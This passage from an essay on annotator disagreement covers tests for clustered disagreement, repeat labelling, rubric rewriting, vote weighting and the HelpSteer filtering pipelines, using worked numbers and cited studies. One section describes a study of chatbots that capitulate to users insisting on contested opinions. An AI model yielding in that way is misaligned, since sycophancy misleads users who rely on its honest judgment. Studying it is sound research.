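The cheapest test uses labels the team already has. Suppose careless slips caused all the disagreement in the invented batch, and every annotator had the same chance q of slipping on every pair. Two annotators then match if both are right or both slip, which happens with probability (1 − q)² + q². Raw agreement in the batch was 0.756, and solving for q gives about 0.142. Five independent annotators with that error rate would produce these splits:

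- five to nothing: (1 − q)⁵ + q⁵ = 0.464
- four to one: 5(1 − q)⁴q + 5(1 − q)q⁴ = 0.387
- three to two: 10(1 − q)³q² + 10(1 − q)²q³ = 0.149

| Split | Predicted from independent slips | Observed in the invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| Five to nothing | 464 | 500 |
| Four to one | 387 | 280 |
| Three to two | 149 | 220 |

Raw agreement is the same in both columns, but the invented batch has more unanimous pairs and many more close splits. The predicted 149 has a standard deviation of only about 11, so an excess of 71 is not luck, which means disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs.

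A few careless annotators wouldn't produce this pattern if the team assigned people to pairs at random, because each label would still have the same average chance of being a slip and the predicted counts would be the same. But if the same five people label a whole block of pairs and all five are tired, they would leave a cluster of close splits in that block. The team can check for this by comparing blocks before attributing the disagreement to the pairs.

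The counts can't show how many pairs people really dispute. Opinion could be evenly divided on 300 pairs, with annotators departing from the common answer 7.2% of the time on the other 700. Or it could be divided 70/30 on 480 pairs, with a departure rate of 4.3% on the other 520. Both possibilities match the observed counts to within two pairs.

Clustering by pair also doesn't identify the cause, because vague criteria, prompts with missing information, facts that are hard to check and differences in taste would all produce it. The next step is to sort the minority labels by annotator. They make up 14.4% of the labels in the invented batch, so a person who labelled 100 pairs should have about 14 of them, and anything from 7 to 21 is unremarkable. Somebody with 35 deserves a closer look, though not automatic removal. If she chose the shorter response in 33 of those 35, she either strongly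 prefers brevity or interprets the rubric differently from the other annotators, and was not clicking at random.

If annotators judge several criteria separately, the team can sort disagreements by criterion too. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for automated grading against rubrics, reports a disagreement rate of 21.5% across 2,793 judgments. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. It was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria with numerical thresholds, but there were only 30 such judgments. The criteria were sorted into these types by keyword search, so the categories are rough.

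In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked at items, annotators and criteria together. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating medical AI, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's response meets a written criterion. The study covered 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

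Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement was therefore specific to particular cases, the same kind of clustering as in the invented batch.

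These figures don't rule out the rubric as a cause of the disagreement. The criterion's share measures how much criteria differ in the disagreement they cause, so if all 34 were equally vague, it would be close to zero, however much disagreement the vagueness caused. A criterion can also be clear for most responses but fail on one that its author didn't foresee, and the analysis attributes that failure to the case.

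### Labelling the same items in another format

If certain items are hard to settle, labellers with different weaknesses should have trouble with the same ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this. Language models agreed much less with a human coder on texts the other human coders disagreed about, and they also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or the codebook, but the pattern can't show which of the two is the cause.

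Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, reached a rather different conclusion by having people label one dataset in two ways. They took 720 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students. The students scored each response by itself from 1 to 5. In a separate task, they chose one response from each pair, or neither, and said how large the difference was. The same two students labelled a given pair in both formats. The researchers left "quality" undefined to allow personal interpretations.

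Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students mostly disagreed on different items. The size of their disagreement on an item correlated at only 0.2 between the formats. The researchers also compared the most disputed items in each format, those where the two students were at least three points apart. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. By a rough calculation, unrelated sets of this size would overlap by 0.1 to 0.15.

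Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that labelling difficulty depends more on task design than on the items, which goes further than their data allow. Two labels per item are a very noisy measure of how disputed it is. Even if opinion is evenly divided between two answers, two people will agree half the time, so an item can easily look disputed in one round and settled in the next even though it hasn't changed.

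The students also never repeated a task in the same format, so an effect of the format can't be separated from ordinary changes of mind. The preference implied by a student's scores matched her direct choice only 60% of the time, but the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were no more consistent about their slight preferences when they repeated a comparison after three days.

The study is still a good reason not to call an item ambiguous because two people disagreed about it once. It also gives some reason to doubt that the same items trouble every labeller, since the items on which small language models disagreed most had an overlap below 0.07 with those that divided the students. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers inferred their preferences from the probability the models assigned to each response, so newer models that label texts directly may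 behave differently.

### Asking the same person again

Having annotators label some items twice helps to distinguish those who hold a view from those who simply had to enter something. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from a person before judging her consistency. In the invented batch, repeating 5% of the labels would add 250. If 50 annotators had each labelled 100 pairs, each would have only five repeats, too few to judge any one person. It would be better to use all 250 repeats on disputed pairs, to find out whether people in the minority generally keep to their answers.

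Most existing datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for accidental ones. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings and counted a comparison as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for two of them differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports two very different counts at the same similarity threshold: 136 of 683 (20%) in the main analysis and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in a robustness check.

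However, the 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of similar but not identical prompts, and the researchers thought the two prompts in four of those pairs should receive different ratings. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the second asks what personal details it holds on its pupils. Annotators rated the second 22.7 points more harmful on average. That is a sensible response to a real difference, but it counts as inconsistency under the 15-point definition.

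The other three pairs are a fairer test, since one researcher judged that they differed only in wording. For these, 70.8% of the comparisons were within 15 points and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Someone could still argue that even these pairs differ in more than wording. For example, two prompts ask how to tamper with a nuclear reactor's boron controls, one to raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the other to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A person could think the first sounds more like sabotage, and its average rating was 79.6, compared with 64.7 for the second.

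In 44 PRISM cases without this problem, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference. For example, an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache received scores of 89 and 15. In another 14 cases, they thought the annotator had formed a judgment on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases show that people contradict themselves but not how often.

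The paper's most striking result uses another definition. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much her harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided that by the variation they would expect in a random selection of her ratings of the same size. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings were as scattered within the theme as across everything she rated. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. (An appendix simulates panels of five, and counts 17 reversed prompts for panels from the more consistent half and 11 for panels from the less consistent half. It gives no percentages.)

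This shows that the filter has a large effect, but not that the filtered labels are better. The ratio can penalise people for making distinctions. An annotator who gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a request for help with stalking will look less consistent on privacy than one who gives both 80. People who mark everything in a sensitive theme as harmful would then seem both consistent and strict, which may partly explain why the two went together. In that case, the filter removes the more lenient view along with some noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen people in advance.

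Repeats also can't show that two annotators interpret the same word differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, and so will a colleague who always takes it to mean "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their disagreement comes from the wording of the question, although it looks exactly like a stable difference in values. To identify the cause, the team has to ask annotators how they understood the word.

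### Comparing reasons and changing the instruction

The simplest way to ask annotators why they disagree about a pair is to have each of them name the rubric sentence she relied on and add a line about why it favours her choice. If they cite different sentences, the rubric contains two considerations without an order of priority. If they cite the same sentence but explain it differently, one of its words needs a definition. Annotators who can't find a relevant sentence have probably used their own taste. If annotators cite the same sentence and understand it the same way but still disagree about whether a response contains an error, somebody should check the facts.

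Whoever sorts these reasons shouldn't see the labels, because it is easy to find carelessness in the reasons of a person who was outvoted. A second reader should sort at least some of them independently. It is realistic to expect agreement of about 0.6, which Zhang and colleagues reached on causes. Stated reasons are also not fully reliable, because an annotator who decided on the spot can produce a good justification afterwards.

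Reasons are worth collecting for some unanimous pairs too. Jayaweera and Dorr note that annotators sometimes choose the same label while interpreting the text differently. If three people preferred a response for its detail and two for its kindness, the rubric has the same gap as on a disputed pair, and the annotators will disagree when the kinder response is the less detailed one.

Changing the instruction is the most direct test because it alters one suspected cause. But if the team adds a sentence and labels the disputed pairs again, it can't assume that the sentence caused any improvement. Some pairs split closely by chance, so close splits would be less common in a second round even with the same rubric. If five new annotators used the same rubric to label each of the 220 pairs that had split three to two, only about 119 or 94 pairs would split that way again, under the two versions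 of the invented batch that fitted the counts above.

The team therefore needs a comparison group. It should randomly assign new annotators to the old rubric or the new one, have both groups label the same pairs, and compare the two groups' splits. Im's study of policy compliance had no such group, so we don't know how much raw agreement would have risen if the annotators had taken a second look without meeting first.

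Both groups should also say which response they would rather receive. Suppose the new sentence tells annotators to prefer the shorter response when the advice is the same. If the group given that sentence labels the necklace pair five to zero but still splits three to two on which response they would rather receive, the rule has settled the label, but their tastes still differ. If their personal preferences also agree, the original annotators were probably answering different questions.

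### Is the rubric usually to blame?

HealthBench provides some of the best evidence on what causes disagreement, because its physicians were applying written criteria rather than choosing whatever they liked. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the prompts for uncertainty. Some of these lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, while others had all the necessary information but asked a question that medicine hasn't settled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases based on these prompts.

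| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled medical questions made no detectable difference. This is surprising, since one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no answer. Perhaps they can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of the dataset's seven criteria groups.

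The result suggests that missing information in the item causes more disagreement than gaps in the rubric. When a user leaves out her age or symptoms, a better definition of "appropriate advice" won't supply them, although the rubric can tell annotators what to assume. However, the tags explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has no known cause. Some of it may come from physicians who would have contradicted themselves if they had graded the same case again, but none did, and 94.1% of HealthBench cases had just two graders. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at a biopsy they had diagnosed as atypia gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

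There isn't good evidence that persistent disagreement *usually* means the rubric is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of the pairs annotators disagreed on and a difference in style in many more, but nobody changed the rubric to see which of those disagreements would disappear.

How far the claim holds also depends on the kind of labelling. Under rule-based labelling, a weaker version is nearly true by definition, because if the rule and the item together settled the answer, and careful annotators could see this, they would agree. Persistent disagreement then means that the rule is incomplete, the item is incomplete, or the judgment is hard to make even with a good rule. Under own-view labelling, the claim is wrong for differences in taste, which the rubric is designed to collect.

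Checking the rubric early still makes sense because a single sentence in it can affect many pairs. If 90 of the 220 close splits in the invented batch involved length, one decision about length would cover all of them, whereas 90 prompts with missing context would each need a separate repair.

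## Rewriting the rubric and labelling again

Suppose the annotators' reasons show that length decided 130 of the 220 pairs that split three to two in the invented batch. The rubric told them only to choose the more helpful response. If the team wants everybody to apply one standard, it now has to decide how much length should count, write that down, and check that the new wording works. (If it wants annotators' own views, it should leave length alone and clarify only the question.)

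### The revision cycle

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A team drafts short definitions of its categories and adds an "I don't know" option, so that nobody has to force a document into a category that doesn't fit. At least two experts independently label the same 40 to 50 documents. They calculate their agreement, discuss the documents they labelled differently, revise the guidelines and label again. Boudoua and colleagues have usually found two rounds to be enough.

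The same experts label in both rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether the guidelines have improved. People who have spent an afternoon arguing about necklaces will remember what they settled, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Annotators who join later have only the document. A stricter version of the cycle would go like this:

1. Several annotators label a pilot sample independently and give their reasons.
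2. The team sorts the disputed items by criterion and starts with the criterion behind the most disputes.
3. Whoever is responsible for the standard writes a rule for that criterion or ranks it against the others.
4. Annotators who took no part in the discussion label the disputed items under the new rubric, while a comparison group uses the old one.
5. Both groups also label new items.

Sorting by criterion keeps the team from writing a separate rule for every item. New items matter because the team wrote its rule while looking at the old ones, and a rule can fit those perfectly without helping with any others.

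### Rewriting "helpful"

Here is an invented replacement for "choose the more helpful response":

1. Choose the response that answers the question the user asked.
2. If both do, choose the one without a factual error that could mislead the user.
3. If that doesn't decide it, choose the one with useful advice that the other lacks.
4. If both give the same advice, choose the shorter one.
5. If none of this decides it, mark a tie.

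When criteria are ranked by priority, a small advantage on a higher criterion beats a large one on a lower criterion. The second rule therefore covers only errors that could mislead somebody, because otherwise a misspelt name would outweigh any amount of good advice.

The necklace pair shows that the new rubric is still vague, now about "the same advice" rather than "helpful". One annotator may count the long response's list of factors as advice, while another thinks that both responses amount to "it depends". The team could define advice as the same if a user would do the same thing after reading either response, and then add the necklace pair as a worked example in which the short response wins. A second example should show the long response winning under the third rule because it also warns that some cheap necklaces contain nickel, which can cause a rash.

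Five new annotators then label each of the 130 length pairs, for a total of 650 labels. The team counts a pair as settled if all five choose the same response. By that test, 100 pairs are settled and 30 stay split, mostly over whether the advice is the same. The new rubric rule doesn't help with the 90 close splits that had other causes, so 120 of the original 220 remain. Settling 100 pairs also removes 200 of the batch's 720 minority labels.

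The rule doesn't account for all 100. Judging by the comparison group, about 20 to 25 of the 130 would probably have come out unanimous with five new annotators and the old rubric.

The length rule also applies to the 780 pairs that did not split three to two. All five annotators may have preferred a long response that should now lose. The team should relabel at least a random sample of those pairs, or the finished dataset will mix labels made under two standards.

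A test on new pairs needs to be fairly large. Suppose the rule reduces close splits from 22% of new pairs to 14%. With 50 pairs under each rubric, that means 7 close splits instead of 11, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 300 pairs under each, the expected counts are 42 instead of 66, which would be much stronger evidence that the rule works.

### Do clearer rules reduce disagreement?

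The best evidence comes from the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short rule | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
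| Long guideline | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The share of mismatched labels was 27.5% under the short rule and 6.3% under the long guideline. Every group labelled the same posts and nobody did a second round, so neither easier items nor practice can explain the difference. As noted earlier, the short rule had no measurable effect, and it didn't systematically change which posts annotators disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given little instruction rely on their own opinions.

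The experiment doesn't show which part of the long guideline made the difference, or whether its labels were better in any way other than consistency. It also used 200 yes-or-no judgments about hate speech, so we can't infer from it how much a better rubric would help with preference pairs, where annotators weigh several qualities of two long texts. But the experiment is good evidence that written guidance can remove most of the disagreement on a contested question if it is detailed enough to apply.

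Most other evidence compares agreement before and after a revision, and usually several things changed in between. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025), two annotators classified learners' mistakes and wrote feedback on them. They worked through batches of 114, 114 and 228 mistakes, discussing their disagreements and updating the guidelines after each batch. The table shows how often they gave exactly the same answer.

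| Decision | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | 63.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Whether a general rule of English covers the error | 70.2% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| Whether the suggested edit is a correction or a hint | 62.3% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
| Which words to highlight | 18.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% |

For the type of error, alpha rose from 0.601 to 0.677 and then 0.794. Clearer guidelines can't explain all of this rise, because each batch contained new mistakes, the annotators gained practice, and both were co-authors of the study who talked between batches. Nobody outside those conversations tried the finished guidelines.

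After the first batch, the team heavily rewrote the section on highlighting. Exact matches on highlighting then rose by 33 percentage points, compared with 4 to 8 points for the other decisions, which had benefited from the same practice. In the third batch, highlighting gained only 2.5 points while the others gained 6 to 10. The timing suggests that the rewrite caused much of the improvement in highlighting, although highlighting also started lowest and had the most room to improve.

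*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports an even larger rise that is harder to interpret. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For instance, somebody who refuses a COVID vaccine because she wants children leaves out the claim that vaccines cause infertility. Three annotators looked for such arguments in four sets of 36 to 40 tweets and met after each set. From the second set on, they had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument. Before the third set, the team specified which topics and opinions counted. Alpha rose from 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third.

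These figures come from merging the labels "implicit premise" and "implicit conclusion". With the labels kept apart, alpha rose from 0.100 to 0.412, a gain of 0.31 instead of 0.44. The annotators also saw new tweets each time and had had more practice and discussion.

In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk blame one annotator, whose work deteriorated in streaks, particularly towards the end of a set. But this annotator and one colleague had a kappa of 0.746 on that set, so the low overall score must come largely from the remaining annotator, who differed from both. (The blamed annotator's written reconstructions may still have been poor, even where the labels matched.)

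In the final labelling campaign, agreement varied even though the guidelines were fixed. The same three people labelled three sets of 185 tweets, and their alphas on the merged labels were 0.571, 0.395 and 0.335. That range of 0.24 is more than half the rise that followed the two revisions, and sets of 40 tweets would normally vary more than sets of 185. The revisions probably helped, because agreement in the first set of 40 was barely above chance, but the study can't show by how much.

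### When annotators agree on the wrong thing

A team can also raise agreement by telling annotators what to do whenever they are unsure. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) studied how chatbots respond when a user insists on a contested opinion without offering new arguments. If the chatbot changed its position, annotators judged whether it had a principled reason or had given in ("capitulation"). In a pilot of 30 conversations, kappa for this judgment was 0.52, below the team's threshold of 0.7.

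The team then required annotators to support every "principled" label with a quotation from the chatbot's reply and to choose "capitulation" whenever the reason was ambiguous. It also added a label for borderline cases, "mixed-leaning-capitulation". Kappa rose to 0.74 on a sample of 60 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A default label for unclear cases can raise agreement without helping annotators understand those cases any better. Suppose that, of 100 changes of position, 20 are clearly principled, 40 are clearly capitulation and 40 are unclear. If two annotators each toss a coin for every unclear case, they will agree on about 80 of the 100, with a kappa of about 0.58, and each will label about 40 as principled. If both follow a default of "capitulation" for unclear cases, they will agree on all 100 and kappa will be 1, but the share labelled principled will fall from about 40% to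 20%.

In the real study, annotators labelled 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes of position as principled, a figure that depends partly on the default. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The methods section treats the reported rate of principled changes as an upper bound, but the limitations section calls the resulting scores conservative. The limitations section must be right, because the default moves doubtful cases out of "principled". To their credit, Vishwarupe and colleagues published the original kappas and settled the new rules before labelling the full set, so readers can make the correction themselves.

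Some of the increase probably had nothing to do with the new rules. Annotators also judged whether the chatbot acknowledged the limits of its perspective and whether it pointed out conflicting views. None of the three changes concerned these judgments, but kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.78 on the first and from 0.68 to 0.81 on the second. Practice or a different mix of conversations may explain these increases and part of the 0.22 rise on the revised judgment.

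In preference data, a rule like "if in doubt, choose the shorter response" would have the same fault. Annotators would agree more, and the reward model would learn to favour brevity in the cases where nobody could tell which response was better. It is safer to have annotators mark those pairs as ties or as cases the rubric doesn't cover, and to count how often they do.

A new rule can lead annotators to agree on the wrong answer. To check for this, the team can sample the pairs that annotators now agree on and show them, without labels, to the person responsible for the standard. She then picks the response she would want the chatbot to give. If she often picks the one the annotators rejected, the rule needs revising, even if kappa is high.

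### Criteria that change during labelling

She may also discover that she wants something different from what she wrote down. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people judging language-model outputs. Judging outputs helps people work out the criteria they need to judge them. Some criteria also depend on the particular outputs people have seen, so nobody could write a complete list at the start.

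Pastor and Oostdijk asked their first annotators to devise their own categories, sort cases from easy to hard, and refine the categories on the next set. The essential criteria began to emerge only after the first meeting. One recurring question was whether a tweet counted as controversial if it made a general political claim unconnected to COVID or immigration. That question is easy to overlook until annotators encounter such a tweet. They eventually decided that content qualified if it could influence opinions, perceptions or behaviour on either topic.

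Drift is helpful during a pilot, but it causes trouble once the main labelling starts. If the standard changes halfway through, two annotators can both follow their instructions and still disagree because one worked earlier. Pastor and Oostdijk had their five final annotators label the same 186 tweets, discussed the results, added examples of common argument patterns and then made no more changes. A team that can't avoid later changes should store the rubric version with every label and relabel the older items that a change affects.

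A new language model can also cause annotators to start disagreeing again. The rewritten rubric above does not clearly cover a response that asks the user a question instead of giving advice. If the old model never did that and the new one often does, annotators will disagree on those pairs even though they agreed before. The team then needs to run another pilot with the new model's responses.

### When to stop

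Boudoua and colleagues suggest stopping when agreement is high enough. They call a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but recommend at least 0.8, so it is unclear whether to stop at 0.7. A fixed target also gives people a reason to add default rules like the one in the chatbot study, since these are the easiest way to reach it.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a different argument that the rubric is finished. For each of seven labelling tasks, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items. The team collected their questions, gave everybody the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear guidelines, which would produce far more random divergence. They report that no two of the five annotators chose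 the same label in only about 1% of cases.

That rate means little unless you know how many labels annotators could choose from. The table compares the reported results with the chance that five people picking labels at random would all choose different ones. It omits medical entity extraction, where annotators mark parts of a text instead of choosing one label for it.

| Task | Labels available | Chance that all five differ | No dominant label | Most common label had only 2 or 3 votes |
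|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease privacy | 2 | 0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Image-text relevance | 3 | 0% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Image attribution | 3 | 0% | 1.1% | 36.6% |
| Social text | 15 | 47% | 1.9% | 53.3% |
| Image classification | 24 | 64% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| Billing scenario | 31 | 71% | 0.0% | 13.9% |

Five people can't all choose different labels when there are only two or three, however bad the guidelines are. The 1% figure also appears to be the average share of items with no dominant label, rather than the share on which all five people differed. That average includes 1.1% of the image attribution items, which had three labels, so those can only be ties, such as two votes each for two labels and one for the third.

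In the tasks with 15 or more labels, the results rule out random choice, but unclear guidelines rarely make people choose at random from 31 categories. More often, two definitions overlap and annotators split between them, so five people cannot give five different answers.

In one of the paper's examples, annotators had to classify a payment to a tea house. The guidelines put beverages under "Food & Dining" and leisure venues such as bars and chess rooms under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators chose food and two chose leisure. A single line assigning tea houses to one category would settle the case, though Ke and colleagues present it as inherent ambiguity. The last column of the table is more informative than the 1%, because overlaps like this would show up there. In the social text task, the most common label got only two or three votes on more than half of the items. Some of those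 items may be hard under any guidelines, and the figures don't show which ones a better rule would fix.

A pilot of 50 items is also small for finding such gaps. If an ambiguity affects 2% of items, a random pilot of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it, although about 30 of the 1,500 items in the main set will have it. The team would need 149 pilot items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 31 categories, 50 items can't include two examples of each.

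A better test is what the remaining disputes have in common. If many of them involve the same two categories or the same sentence of the rubric, another revision is worthwhile. It is reasonable to stop when a fresh set of items raises no new question that affects more than a few of them, and new annotators who have only the written rubric agree about as well as those who helped write it.

Some disagreement is likely to remain after the rubric is rewritten. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), which proposes a way to define hate speech for different tasks, notes that experts may differ even in criminal law, the most rule-bound setting it considers. More rules also give annotators more to read and remember. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages. In the study by Ke and colleagues, the task with the longest guidelines had the lowest agreement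 and the one with the shortest had the highest, presumably because harder tasks need more explanation and still produce more disagreement.

For the invented batch, the team should probably try once more to define "the same advice", since 30 pairs depend on it. They should look more closely at the other 90 before writing another rule. If a dozen of those disagreements come from one missing definition, the team should add it. If each has a different cause, each new rule would settle only a pair or two, and the team should stop revising.

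## Discarding minority labels

After the rewrite, the invented batch still has 520 minority labels. Each of the 280 pairs that split four to one has one, and each of the 120 that split three to two has two. This counts the 30 length pairs that stayed split as three to two. Most developers would train without the minority labels. They could do that in four ways, each with a different effect on the necklace pair, where three annotators preferred the long response and two preferred the short one.

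| Operation | What the team does | The necklace pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoting a label | Trains on the majority label and keeps the others on file | "Long", recorded as three to two |
| Deleting an outlying label | Removes labels that are far from the rest | "Long", recorded as three to nothing |
| Deleting a disputed item | Removes the pair and all its labels | Gone |
| Removing an annotator | Removes everything one person labelled | Three to one or two to two, depending on who goes |

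Outvoting does the least damage, because a team that stores every label can recount the votes later. Deleting outlying labels makes it look as though nobody dissented. Deleting disputed items also removes majority labels. Dropping the 120 close pairs would remove 600 labels, 360 of which were in the majority. Removing an annotator affects even pairs that nobody disputed. Removing the annotator from the earlier example, who was in the minority on 35 of her 100 pairs, would also discard the 65 labels on which she sided with the majority and turn some three-to-two votes into ties.

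For HelpSteer2, Wang et al. and their annotation vendor combined several of these operations. They kept the three labels that agreed most out of up to five, removed annotators who seemed "untrusted" or consistently had low agreement with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were still more than 2 points apart. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then 0.791. But the team also clarified the guidelines during this process, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, so it isn't known how much of the first increase came from deletion rather than better instructions.

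They also acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences, which is why they tolerated differences of up to 2 points. Removing people for low agreement makes no such allowance for careful annotators with unusual taste. (Ghafouri and colleagues' filter compares each annotator with herself instead, which has the faults described earlier.)

### Weighting votes by reliability

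A team can also keep everybody's labels and weight them by reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does. In a simple version for preference pairs, both responses are equally likely to be the better one at the start, and an annotator who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The team adds the weights of the annotators who chose A, subtracts the weights of those who chose B, and applies the logistic function to the result. This gives the probability that A is the true answer.

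Suppose two annotators who are right 95% of the time choose A, and three who are right 65% of the time choose B. The weights are 2.94 and 0.62, so A gets 5.89 and B gets 1.86. The difference of 4.03 means a 98% probability that A is right, although B won the vote. Somebody who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. Below that the weight is negative, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B. (The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, which lets it correct for a habit such as favouring the first response.)

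Because the method assumes one true answer, it treats unusual taste as poor judgment. It would estimate the accuracy of the annotator with 35 minority labels at roughly 65% and give her a weight of 0.62, while a colleague with 10 would get 2.20. Her vote would then count for less than a third of his on every pair, including pairs where one response contains a factual error and her preference for short answers is irrelevant.

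The resulting probability is also easy to misread as the share of people who prefer the majority's answer, when it is the probability that the answer is correct. If five annotators who are each right 90% of the time split three to two, that probability is 90%. If a hundred such annotators split 60 to 40, it is almost 100%, even though four in ten prefer the other response.

### Keeping the three closest labels

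The chip maker NVIDIA, which produced HelpSteer2, used a more elaborate filter for a companion dataset of direct comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe how three to five people compared two responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no 0, because the team wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of sitting on the fence. Annotators could also say that neither response was valid, and the team left those labels out. It then processed each pair as follows:

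1. Keep the three labels that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three are more than 2 points apart.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Exclude the pair from training if the result is 0.

The second step removed 10% of the pairs, and the fourth removed 22% of the rest. That left 7,118 pairs, or roughly 70% of the original set. The first and third examples below come from the paper, and the other two are invented.

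| Labels | Closest three | Spread | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | None | Dropped |
| −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −2 | Kept as "Response 1 is better" |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Excluded from training |
| −3, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 2 | −2 | Kept as "Response 1 is better" |

In the second example, two of the five annotators preferred Response 2, one of them strongly, but the pair goes into training as a clear win for Response 1. The average of all five labels is 0, so the pair would have failed the fourth step if the first step hadn't removed the dissenters. Meanwhile, the pipeline excludes the third example, where the annotators had only slight preferences.

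The fourth example adds a label of −2 to the first example, which turns a pair too disputed to use into a clear preference. If the fifth annotator had chosen 2 instead, the three closest labels would have been 2, 2 and 3, and the pair would have gone into training as a win for Response 2.

The second step cannot remove a pair with five usable labels, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and labels on the same side of the scale are at most 2 points apart. It can only remove pairs with fewer labels, so whether a pair counts as too disputed depends partly on how many people labelled it.

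Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied nearly the same rules to a larger dataset. They dropped a pair if even one annotator found neither response valid. They did not train on the pairs that averaged 0 but released them, so other developers can still use them. Their published dataset has 40,476 pairs.

A large spread among annotators may mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The labels are faulty only in the second case, but the filter treats both the same way.

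Excluding pairs with an average of 0 also removes more pairs where annotators are cautious. In the multilingual part of the dataset, which a different vendor handled, the averages cluster around 0, while elsewhere they peak near −2 and 2, so the multilingual part loses a larger share of its pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

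### Why agreement rises

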